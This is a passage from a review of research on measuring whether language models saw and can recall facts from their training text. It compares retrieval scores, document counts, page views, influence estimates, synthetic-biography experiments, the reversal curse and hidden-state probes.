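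Another experiment points to this problem. The researchers gave the models the original SQuAD passages, which contain the answers, for both supported and unsupported questions. The 1.9- and 2.2-billion-parameter models were still 10 to 13 percentage points more accurate on supported questions. The researchers concluded that knowledge from training adds to what a model gets from the passage. But when a language model marked the answers and accepted other wordings, the gap was only 4 to 6 points. Much of the larger gap may therefore come from the form of the answers.

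The number of supporting documents was also related to accuracy. At the two larger model sizes, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for high-frequency answers as for rare ones. Giving the models a passage from FineWeb-Edu weakened this relationship, especially on SQuAD, but didn't remove it.

The smallest models showed no such increase, and the researchers suggest that they have too little capacity to memorize facts. But the models may instead have been bad at answering questions, since they got less than 3% right even when the prompt included a FineWeb-Edu passage with the answer. In that case, their closed-book scores would be a poor measure of what they had stored.

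Documents on the right subject can also lower a model's accuracy if they lack the answer. For each question, the researchers took the highest-ranked document without the answer and added a random 200-word excerpt from it to the prompt. One 1.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions, as marked by a language model, fell from 22.6% to 19.4%. The same model scored 49.2% when given only a passage that contained the answer. Adding one irrelevant excerpt between that passage and the question reduced this to 44.7%, and adding four reduced it to 37.8%. The model did worst when the useful passage was in the middle of the irrelevant ones.

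### What the check can miss

An "unsupported" label means that the search failed, but the answer may still be in the training text. The program examines only about one document in a million for each question. A page without the question's main words may not reach the top 100. The word match can also reject a good document, such as one with "Dec. 1972" when the listed answer is "December 1972".

The researchers regard the very low accuracy on unsupported questions as evidence that the labels are correct. Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how many answers the search missed. If the model did as well on questions whose answers the search had missed as on supported ones, such questions could make up at most 0.8 / 19.6, or about 4%, of the unsupported group in Natural Questions, and 1.5 / 11.4, or about 13%, in SQuAD. The real shares could be higher, because answers the search misses are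 probably rare in the corpus, and the models recall rare answers less often.

The judge, Qwen3-8B, can wrongly accept or reject a passage. It is a fairly small model, and one wrong acceptance among as many as 100 documents is enough to label a question as supported. It also receives only part of each document, so it may reject a passage because the subject's name appears more than 256 words from the answer.

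A "supported" label also refers to the whole corpus, but the default nanochat recipe leaves most of it out. If only one document answers a question, the model was probably never trained on that document. This should weaken the relationship between support and accuracy, especially for rare answers.

All the models are tiny by current standards, and accuracy rose steeply with size. A much larger model trained on the same text might recall many of the rare answers, so the percentages can't be applied to systems such as GPT-5. The procedure would work for a model of any size if outsiders could search its training text.

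*NanoKnow* also needs the correct answer in advance, as does the quiz set that Kusuma and colleagues built for Pythia. A language model could instead read the closest passages and judge whether they meet the definition of sufficiency in *Sufficient Context*, which doesn't require a known answer. This would work for a user's new question, but the model would also accept a passage that names the wrong person. *NanoKnow* avoids that error because it looks only for the right answer. For the same reason, it gives a question the same label whether the rest of the corpus supports that answer or repeats a common mistake.

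## Do counts and influence estimates measure exposure better than similarity?

In *NanoKnow*, the larger models were more accurate when more training documents contained the answer. Other researchers have based measures of exposure on such counts, or have tried to calculate which training texts changed a model's answer. On factual questions, the best of these measures have predicted accuracy better than similarity did in the studies described so far. But most of them require knowing the correct answer, and some require access to the model's parameters.

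### Counting documents that name the subject and the answer

For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Earlier work had found that when a text names both parts of a fact, it often states the fact too. Their procedure has four steps:

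1. A program called an entity linker identifies the people, places and things in each document, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same man.
2. For each of these entities, the program lists the documents that mention it.
3. The linker then finds the entities in a test question and its answer. If the question names several, the researchers use the one that shares the most documents with the answer.
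4. The number of documents on both lists is the count.

Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text included the Pile, C4 and the English part of ROOTS, the corpus used to train the BLOOM models.

The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA trivia questions that had around 10 matching documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The other BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family showed the same trend.

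The count is a rough measure. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question, 27% had some relevant information, and 40% had none. Such errors affect a count less than a maximum similarity score. If a question has 10,000 matches, thousands of them probably contain the answer, whereas the maximum depends on a single passage that may not.

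Questions with few documents might also be harder for other reasons. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people had answered the Natural Questions when they could read the relevant Wikipedia page. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so these questions are not harder to understand, though they could still be harder to answer from memory.

The researchers also tried counting documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's. Both counts rose with accuracy overall, but neither was related to accuracy among questions for which fewer than five documents named both entities. The single counts seem to predict accuracy mainly because famous names appear together with more other names. Retrieval scores have a similar weakness because they can also be higher for subjects with more text.

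Counts are fairly consistent from one corpus to another. For the TriviaQA questions, the rank correlations between document counts in five corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, and Wikipedia's correlation with the Pile was 0.87. This suggests that Wikipedia is a reasonable substitute for other corpora when counting documents about trivia. But the researchers had dropped questions with no matching documents, so the correlations are weak evidence about facts that are missing from one corpus. They also don't show that cosine similarities would agree as well across corpora.

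Newer tools find more of the relevant text. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labeled the entities in English Wikipedia and trained 12 small models on it. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team and also cover phrases such as "the team". When the researchers used these labels to retrieve passages about an entity, more than 97% were correct, even far down the list. With string matching, as few as 27% were correct.

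The *LMEnt* models answered up to 7.4% of one set of factual questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training text. Gottesman and colleagues also found that during training, models learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. A high count therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model still has the fact.

### Removing the documents and training again

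To test whether the documents cause the higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document matching those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, and both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

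There is no comparable evidence about similarity for factual questions. The closest is the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, in which tuning a model on similar but non-equivalent items barely changed its accuracy.

The C4 experiment lacked a control for training length. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. The researchers reported results only for questions whose documents they had deleted, and shorter training could also have lowered accuracy on those questions. Deleting 30% of the documents at random would have measured this effect. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) includes such a control, in which removing a similar amount of other text barely changed accuracy.

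That study also found that the model still got many of the facts right in Persian after the researchers had removed every Persian sentence that named both the subject and the answer. Removing every sentence about the subject was better at preventing this, which suggests that the model had learned from clues in the surrounding text.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on Wikipedia, one with and one without the sentences that supported the facts the first model had learned. They removed sentences that named both a fact's subject and its answer and, for less common names, sentences that mentioned either one. On 3,221 facts whose subject and answer had appeared together at least ten times, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

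This small drop is the net result of larger changes. The first model knew about 660 of the facts. The second model missed 261 of these but still knew about 400, even though their supporting sentences had been removed. The totals imply that it also got about 160 facts right that the first model got wrong. The researchers think this happened because the removal made some wrong answers less likely. With less text about Warsaw, for example, a model is more likely to choose Prague as the Czech capital. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Their filters also probably missed some supporting sentences.

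Models can also answer correctly without any matching text. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) reports such cases and attributes them to some answers being common in general and to the models' knowledge of related facts.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited documents that matched simple facts or exam questions, then repeated part of a model's pretraining. For simple facts, they looked for documents that named both the subject and the answer. Exam questions often lack such a pair of names, so they used search programs to find documents for those. Their results support a link between learning and how names appear together in documents, but they concluded that neither way of finding documents fully explains what a model can do.

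### Page views as a cheap substitute

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) estimated exposure from the monthly views of the Wikipedia page on a question's subject, instead of searching training text. They assumed that people write more about subjects that more people look up. Page views are free and available even when a company keeps its training corpus private.

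The researchers created PopQA because existing question sets mostly covered popular subjects. It has about 14,000 questions on subjects of widely varying popularity, which they generated from a database using 16 types of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Across the ten models they tested, the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for a version of GPT-3. The retrieval score in the GPT-4o study had a correlation of 0.034 with accuracy, though page views might not have correlated more strongly on that study's questions.

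Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right, and GPT-3 got 19%.

Page views did not predict accuracy for every type of fact. Models often gave the correct country even for obscure subjects, probably because they could guess it from the subject's name. For questions about color, they often gave a common answer such as red. A model can get both kinds of question right without having stored the fact.

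Page views are also counted per subject, so every question about Oasis gets the same number, whether it asks for the singer's name or the venue of the first gig. A retrieval score can at least differ between those questions.

Mallen and colleagues built a system that searched Wikipedia only if the popularity of a question's subject, measured by page views, was below a cutoff, because retrieved documents sometimes caused large models to give wrong answers about popular subjects. This improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

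### Adding the size of the model

A question's retrieval score is the same for every model, but larger models retain more of their training text. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter one. A similarity cutoff that suits one of these models would therefore be wrong for the other.

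Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMI*, proposed a formula that includes both document counts and model size. It uses the shares of documents that contain the subject, P(s), the answer, P(o), and both, P(s, o):

I = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

MI = log₂(I)

SMI = (MI rescaled from 0 to 1)^(1 + 1/Φ)

The fraction compares how often the two names appear together with how often they would by chance. The researchers argue that Nvidia's headquarters are easier to learn than Apple's because the word "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts. Φ is the number of parameters in billions. The rescaling maps an MI of −30 to 0 and an MI of 0 to 1.

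Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 10,000 name the subject, 100,000 name the answer and 1,000 name both. By chance, only 10 would name both, so the fraction is 100. With base-2 logarithms, MI is about −13.9, which rescales to 0.54. The SMI is then 0.29 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.51 for one with 10 billion and 0.54 for one with 176 billion. The formula fails if the names appear together no more often than they would by chance, because I is then zero or negative and has no logarithm.

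The researchers tested 24 models, from 14 million to 176 billion parameters, on 12,671 facts. They asked about each fact in 20 wordings, 20 times each. Then they grouped facts with similar scores and fitted a straight line to the groups' average accuracy. These are the R² values for some of the models, where 1 means that the averages fall exactly on the line:

| Model | Parameters | Documents naming both (log) | MI | SMI |
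|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The R² for SMI was above 0.75 for every model with more than a billion parameters, but averaging removes most of the variation between individual facts. For Pythia 12B, the mean squared error on single facts was about 0.075, so SMI's predictions of accuracy were typically wrong by about 27 percentage points. Predictions that used only the documents that name both were wrong by about 30 points. SMI therefore predicts accuracy much better for large groups of facts than for single facts.

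The study also gives little evidence for the size term. Jiang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model, so Φ was constant in each fit. A constant exponent can change the shape of the relationship between score and accuracy but not the ranking of the facts, so MI and SMI would have the same AUROC within each model. To show that the formula accounts for size, they would need to fit one line to all the models together.

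The results also depend on the unit for Φ. The researchers define Φ in billions of parameters, but their main figures for BLOOM match those they list for a unit of ten billion. With a unit of one billion, two BLOOM models with more than a billion parameters fall slightly below 0.75.

Forecasts based on size are even riskier. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extended a straight line through the BLOOM results and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The much newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. Those facts were not chosen for being rare, but the result is a good reason to doubt the forecast.

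### Comparing a model's outputs with phrase frequencies

None of the measures so far uses the model's outputs. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared those outputs directly with the training text. They paired short phrases from questions with phrases of similar meaning from the answers, using embeddings to find the pairs. For each pair, they calculated:

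corpus probability = count of documents with both phrases / count of the question phrase

They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to answer phrases with a higher corpus probability. They called the rank correlation between the two probabilities "distributional memorization".

For the Pythia models, the correlation was strongest on TriviaQA, at over 0.35, and grew with model size. On the more factual subjects in MMLU, the exam benchmark, it was above 0.25 with the best version of the measure but shrank as models got larger. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

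Yet performance on all four tasks generally rose with the number of matching phrase pairs, at least for models with more than 410 million parameters. A model can evidently get better at translation by training on more French, even if its word choices don't follow the frequencies of particular phrases. So a count may predict performance even when the model isn't recalling specific text.

Wang and colleagues treat a low correlation as evidence of generalization, meaning the model goes beyond its training text. But a model that is bad at a task would also have a low correlation. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so their results on GSM8K are weak evidence of generalization.

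A later study, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), uses a version of the measure that predicts each word from the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the corpus, so it needs no phrase pairs. Wang and colleagues had also tried this version, and it matched the models' probabilities no better than phrase pairs did, and often worse.

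They also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions that came before the questions to include or avoid phrases common in the training corpus. OLMo 7B got 36.4% of TriviaQA right with the common phrasing and 29.8% with the rare phrasing. On GSM8K, it did slightly better with the rare phrasing. The researchers compared only one instruction of each kind per task, so something else about the instructions may explain the gap. If phrasing is the cause, similarity to training text affects whether a model recalls a fact, as well as indicating whether the model saw that fact in training.

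### Which training texts changed the answer?

Influence estimates address a more direct question: how would the model's output change if a certain text had been missing from its training? Retraining the model without each text in turn would take far too much computation. Researchers estimate the effect from gradients instead. A text's gradient describes how small changes to each parameter would affect the model's error on that text, so it determines how training on the text adjusts the model. The basic formula is:

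influence(z, q) = g(q) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for a training text z, and g(q) is the gradient for the question together with its answer. The matrix H describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z should make the answer more probable. Many methods scale the gradients to length 1, which turns the result into a cosine similarity. This score compares the two texts' effects on one particular model, whereas a retrieval score compares their meanings.

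*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether gradients could identify the sentences from which a model had learned a fact. The researchers tuned the model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences and selected facts that it got right only after tuning. BM25, which uses no information about the model, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78. Gradients scored at most 0.62, embeddings taken from mT5 at most 0.64, and the two combined 0.68. BM25 scored highest even though the other methods only had to rank a short list that was certain to include the right sentences.

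Shared words explain much of BM25's success. In a second test, the researchers used invented entities with several names, so that "entity-3300" could also appear as "entity-MMMCCC". Gradients scored a perfect 1.00, and BM25 scored 0.88. Gradients may also have done worse on the real facts because mT5 had already partly learned some of them. Once a model assigns high probability to the right answer, the gradient is close to zero and provides little information.

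### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and applied a gradient method called TrackStar to all 365 million passages of that text. For 5,415 facts, they compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, an embedding model of the kind used for retrieval scores.

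They used another language model to check whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. They also measured how much the probability of the right answer rose after one more training step on a retrieved passage, averaged over the top ten.

| Method | Facts stated in the top ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
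| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The two methods that compare texts were much better at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar found passages that changed the answer more. In a test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labeled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for those TrackStar selected.

Gecko's 82.6% is encouraging for embedding searches, but the queries included the correct answers, which a search with a user's new question would lack.

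The second measure gives TrackStar an advantage, because TrackStar ranks passages by gradients from the finished model and the extra training step uses such a gradient too. The test also shows which passages would change the model now, and these may not be the ones it originally learned from. If the model already knows a fact well, training on it again will have little effect.

Many of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a professor, Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one influential passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Others were noise, such as a podcast about comics for a question about where Cadillac was formed.

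The 2026 experiments on Wikipedia showed the same pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten most influential sentences for facts that a model had learned only when the supporting sentences were included. Only 19% contained both the subject and the answer, while 66% contained just one. Part of this was an artifact of scaling the gradients, which gives extra weight to names in very short texts. As a result, 22% of the top-scoring sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

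These results limit what similarity can show about access to knowledge. A training passage that states a fact is evidence that the model was exposed to that fact, but the model's answer may depend more on other text.

The gap may be smaller for the best current models. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew and trained for longer, the passages TrackStar picked were more likely to state the fact. Their largest model was small by today's standards, and outsiders cannot run the same test on models whose parameters are private. Even for open models, the test needs a lot of storage. The gradient index for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

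### The measures side by side

Document counts are the best-supported measure of exposure to facts. They predict accuracy in several model families, and deleting the counted documents lowers accuracy. But a system can't use counts for a new question, because counting requires the correct answer. Retrieval scores and page views don't require the answer, and page views have performed better so far. A fair comparison would test all three measures on the same questions and model.

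| Measure | Input needed | Is the model consulted? | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score | Question and searchable text | No | Paraphrases of test questions raise accuracy when added to training, but Yauney and colleagues found no link between the score and right answers |
| Document count | Question, correct answer and searchable text | No | Accuracy rises from 25% to over 55% between 10 and 10,000 documents, and falls when Kandpal and colleagues delete them |
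| Page views | Name of the subject | No | Correlation with accuracy of up to about 0.4 |
| SMI | Same as document count, plus model size | Only its size | R² above 0.75 for grouped facts in models with over 1 billion parameters |
| Match with phrase frequencies | Question, correct answer and training text | Yes, its output probabilities | Rank correlation above 0.35 on TriviaQA |
| Influence estimate | Question, answer and training text | Yes, its parameters | TrackStar's passages raise the answer's probability 2.5 times as much as BM25's |

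## Does having seen the answer mean the model can give it?

Even if a search found every training passage that states the answer to a question, the model might still get the question wrong. The largest BLOOM model missed many TriviaQA questions that had around 10,000 matching documents. Models also answer some questions correctly when no training passage states the answer. The reasons are hard to find by studying real text, because nobody controls how often a fact appears or how it is worded. Some researchers have therefore trained models on invented facts.

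### Facts stored in one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton and worked at Meta. The researchers trained a small model on only the biographies, then tuned it on six questions and answers about each person in half of the group. They then asked it the same six questions about the other half. The model had trained on these people's biographies, but not on any questions about them.

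With one biography per person, the model learned the text almost perfectly. When it continued a biography, it got the first token of each fact right more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times failed too. Varying the training text worked much better:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
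|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To find the reason, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a fact from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text). When the model had been trained on a single biography of each person, a probe identified the employer about 2% of the time at earlier words and almost 100% of the time at the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned roughly that a person with this birth date, home town and degree works at Meta, but it had not linked Meta to the name Anya Briar Forger, which is all that a question provides. When the model had been trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before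 any of them had appeared in the text.

A search for "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" would find her biography in either training corpus, probably with a similar cosine similarity. The retrieval score would therefore be nearly the same for a model that gets 9.7% right and one that gets 96.6% right. A document count would distinguish one biography from five, but it would be the same whether the five gave their facts in a fixed order or a shuffled one. Real documents about a subject usually vary in wording and order, which may be one reason document counts predict accuracy fairly well.

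Real models are also trained in ways that make this failure less likely. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training text, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Ordinary web text likewise contains many questions with answers. Accuracy for people with a single biography also rose when other people had several varied ones, so text about celebrities may help a model recall facts about obscure people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapted these biographies, also treats varied wording as crucial to learning facts rather than memorizing text.

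### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described another failure, which they called the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B. For example, a model trained on their invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can learn to complete "Daphne Barrington is the director of" and still fail to name her when asked who directed it.

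"A is B" is shorthand, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against taking it literally. The reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice". But "Oasis is a band" does not imply that a band is Oasis, so a model that doesn't draw that conclusion is not showing the reversal curse.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the problem on four sets of invented facts. They trained models on many facts in both directions, to teach them that the relationships could be reversed, but trained them on the test facts only in the forward direction. Models trained the standard way, to predict the next word, got close to 0% of the reversed test questions right.

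Accuracy was much higher when training also blanked out words and had the model fill them in. On the facts about invented celebrities, a version of the language model BERT reached 86.4% and Google's Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0%. When the researchers never blanked out the name that answered the reversed question, accuracy fell to 0%, so the models evidently needed training in producing that name.

Even the successful models seemed to store each direction separately. Their hidden states for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a probe could not tell whether two hidden states came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so the two directions may still be linked in a nonlinear way.

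The reversal curse is much weaker for strong models and real facts. When Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 about facts it had stored, without letting it reason first, it recalled 82.9% in the direction used by the source text and 74% in reverse. The gap may be smaller because real text often states a fact both ways. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models tested and about as hard for the other four.

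Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. But the answer options may instead have let the model use the forward association. If "Oasis" is an option for "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?", the model can start from Oasis and check where the band first played. This explanation fits the evidence that the two directions are stored separately.

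A retrieval score does little to reveal this problem. The sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" is close in meaning to both the forward and the reverse question. It also answers both, so checking that the passage contains the answer doesn't help either.

### Recall in strong models

For the strongest models, recall now seems to be a bigger problem than storage. Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers to each question. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts it had not stored fell from 85% to 23%. But it couldn't reliably produce many of the newly stored facts. When the Gemma 3 models answered without reasoning, the share of facts they had stored but did not recall peaked at 40%.

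The difference is clearest for rare facts. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. If page views reflect how often a fact occurs in training text, then frequency affects whether a strong model can recall a fact more than whether it stores the fact.

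These recall figures count a fact as recalled only if GPT-5 passes all four questions about it, two of which are reversed, so a fact it can state in only one direction counts as a failure. Someone asking ordinary forward questions would see fewer failures than the totals suggest.

The study also provides direct, though unintended, evidence about similarity. The researchers asked each question twice, once in words taken closely from the Wikipedia passage and once in more natural words. They found no significant difference in performance across 104 statistical comparisons. The Wikipedia wording was presumably closer to the training text, so being closer did not make the facts easier to recall on average. This does not contradict the biography experiments, which varied the training text rather than the questions.

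### Hidden knowledge

Calderon and colleagues inferred storage from what models wrote. Other researchers have looked for stored facts in hidden states, including facts that a model almost never produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. The questions concerned spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each one, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured how well different scores ranked the answers:

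K = correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all correct-wrong pairs

K works like an AUROC calculated within a single question. The researchers tried three scores based on the model's output probabilities. Two used the probability of writing the answer, with and without an adjustment for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model an answer and used the probability that it would call the answer true. They compared these scores with a probe trained on hidden states from other questions.

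One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The list had two correct and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer had the higher probability in three of those pairs, for a K of 0.375. The probe ranked both correct answers first, for a K of 1.

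The probe had a higher average K than any output score for every model and type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%, so a wrong answer would still have scored highest on most questions.

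Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar signal with only 50 labeled questions. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the correct one, and they averaged these differences to get a direction. They then scored new answers by how far their hidden states pointed in that direction. This raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a set of multiple-choice science questions from 41.0% to 61.1%. For judging single answers as right or wrong, the score had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's text.

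The probability of writing an answer is a weak baseline, because asking the model whether the answer was true always worked better in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the direction learned from factual questions was almost at right angles to the one for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and did not work on that test. The method may therefore be detecting what correct answers on a particular test have in common, rather than a general signal for truth.

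Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most such knowledge isn't hidden. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. It answered yes every time and was right exactly half the time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, which looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge.

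But the model's own outputs contained most of the same information. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but "yes" scored higher every time. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had about the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and the score gap had one of 0.980.

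This doesn't refute the 2025 result. The logic questions included all the information needed to answer them, so they did not test recall of stored facts. Also, K depends only on how a score ranks the answers to a question, so a general bias toward yes would not lower it.

Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. This is a bigger problem for the hidden-knowledge studies, because a probe may be picking up on what a correct answer tends to look like. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing answers to the same question, but they reported no test based on the answer text alone. There is fairly good evidence that models can rank some answers they almost never produce, but the 40% figure may overstate how much of this reflects stored facts.

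### Thirty wordings of the same question

Kim and colleagues define knowledge by a model's behavior, which avoids the question of what its hidden states contain. By their definition, a fact is accessible if the model gives even one correct answer. To look for one, they combined 30 equivalent wordings of each question with several instructions and five settings for how the model picks its words. With their three basic instructions, that makes 450 combinations. They call a wrong answer a semantic illusion if any combination produces the right one, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt.

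About ten wordings gave nearly the same labels as all 30. The labels also stayed mostly the same when the researchers changed the settings. A Llama model gave word-for-word identical responses only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

An answer can be "accessible" in this sense even if a user is unlikely to get it. For the typical semantic illusion, only about five of the 30 wordings (17%) worked with Gemma and four (13%) with Llama. A model could also succeed by luck. If it had a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time, and the guesses were independent, it would succeed at least once in 30 attempts 79% of the time. Real guesses are less independent because a model often repeats the same wrong answer, but questions with few plausible answers are still easy to guess.

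Kumaran and colleagues also used the word "accessible" in their GPT-4o study, but based it on the results of a Wikipedia search. Their search measure depends on the text and the search program, while the rewording measure depends on the model's answers. A model might get a question right on the third wording even though the search found nothing. The biography models are the opposite case, because a search would find the exact answer but the model can't give it. Unlike the search measure, the rewording measure needs the correct answer to mark the responses.

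The share of wordings that lead a model to the same answer is a finer measure of its knowledge than whether it succeeds once or every time. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, asked models to complete each of 7,731 facts in five wordings. They averaged each model's confidence in its chosen answer across the wordings, counting a wording as zero if it led to a different answer. For Gemma 2B, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 11.3 percentage points with one wording to 3.2 with the five-wording average. A correct answer to a single wording is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem.

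### Facts that no passage states

Models can also produce facts that their training text never states directly. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". It almost never correctly answered reversed questions such as "Who is Bob's wife?" When they added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about anyone's marriage, success on the reversed questions rose to 50%.

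To explain this, the researchers analyzed a one-layer model whose knowledge is a grid of numbers. Each number says how strongly one name points to another. The model gives an answer correctly if its margin is positive:

margin = score of the correct name − score of a wrong name

After training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar facts, the grid links Alice to Bob. But it links Bob no more strongly to Alice than to any other wife, so the margin for the reversed question is zero. The identity statements add links from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Together with the link from Alice to Bob, these fill three corners of a square. Training tends to find the simplest grid, in a precise mathematical sense, that fits the data, and the simplest grid also fills the fourth corner, from Bob to Alice, which makes the margin positive.

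The proof assumes that the model represents "wife of" as the opposite of "husband of", which real models may do only approximately. The result seems to conflict with the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that a model must practice producing the name it will be asked for, but "The name of Alice is Alice" gives the model some of that practice without mentioning Bob.

Ma and colleagues proved that, in their simple model, this is equivalent to out-of-context reasoning, which means combining facts from separate parts of the training text. For example, if the training text says that John lives in Japan, that John speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan, a model might infer that Mike speaks Japanese too. They also cite an earlier experiment in which identity statements let a model chain two facts together after training only on the individual facts.

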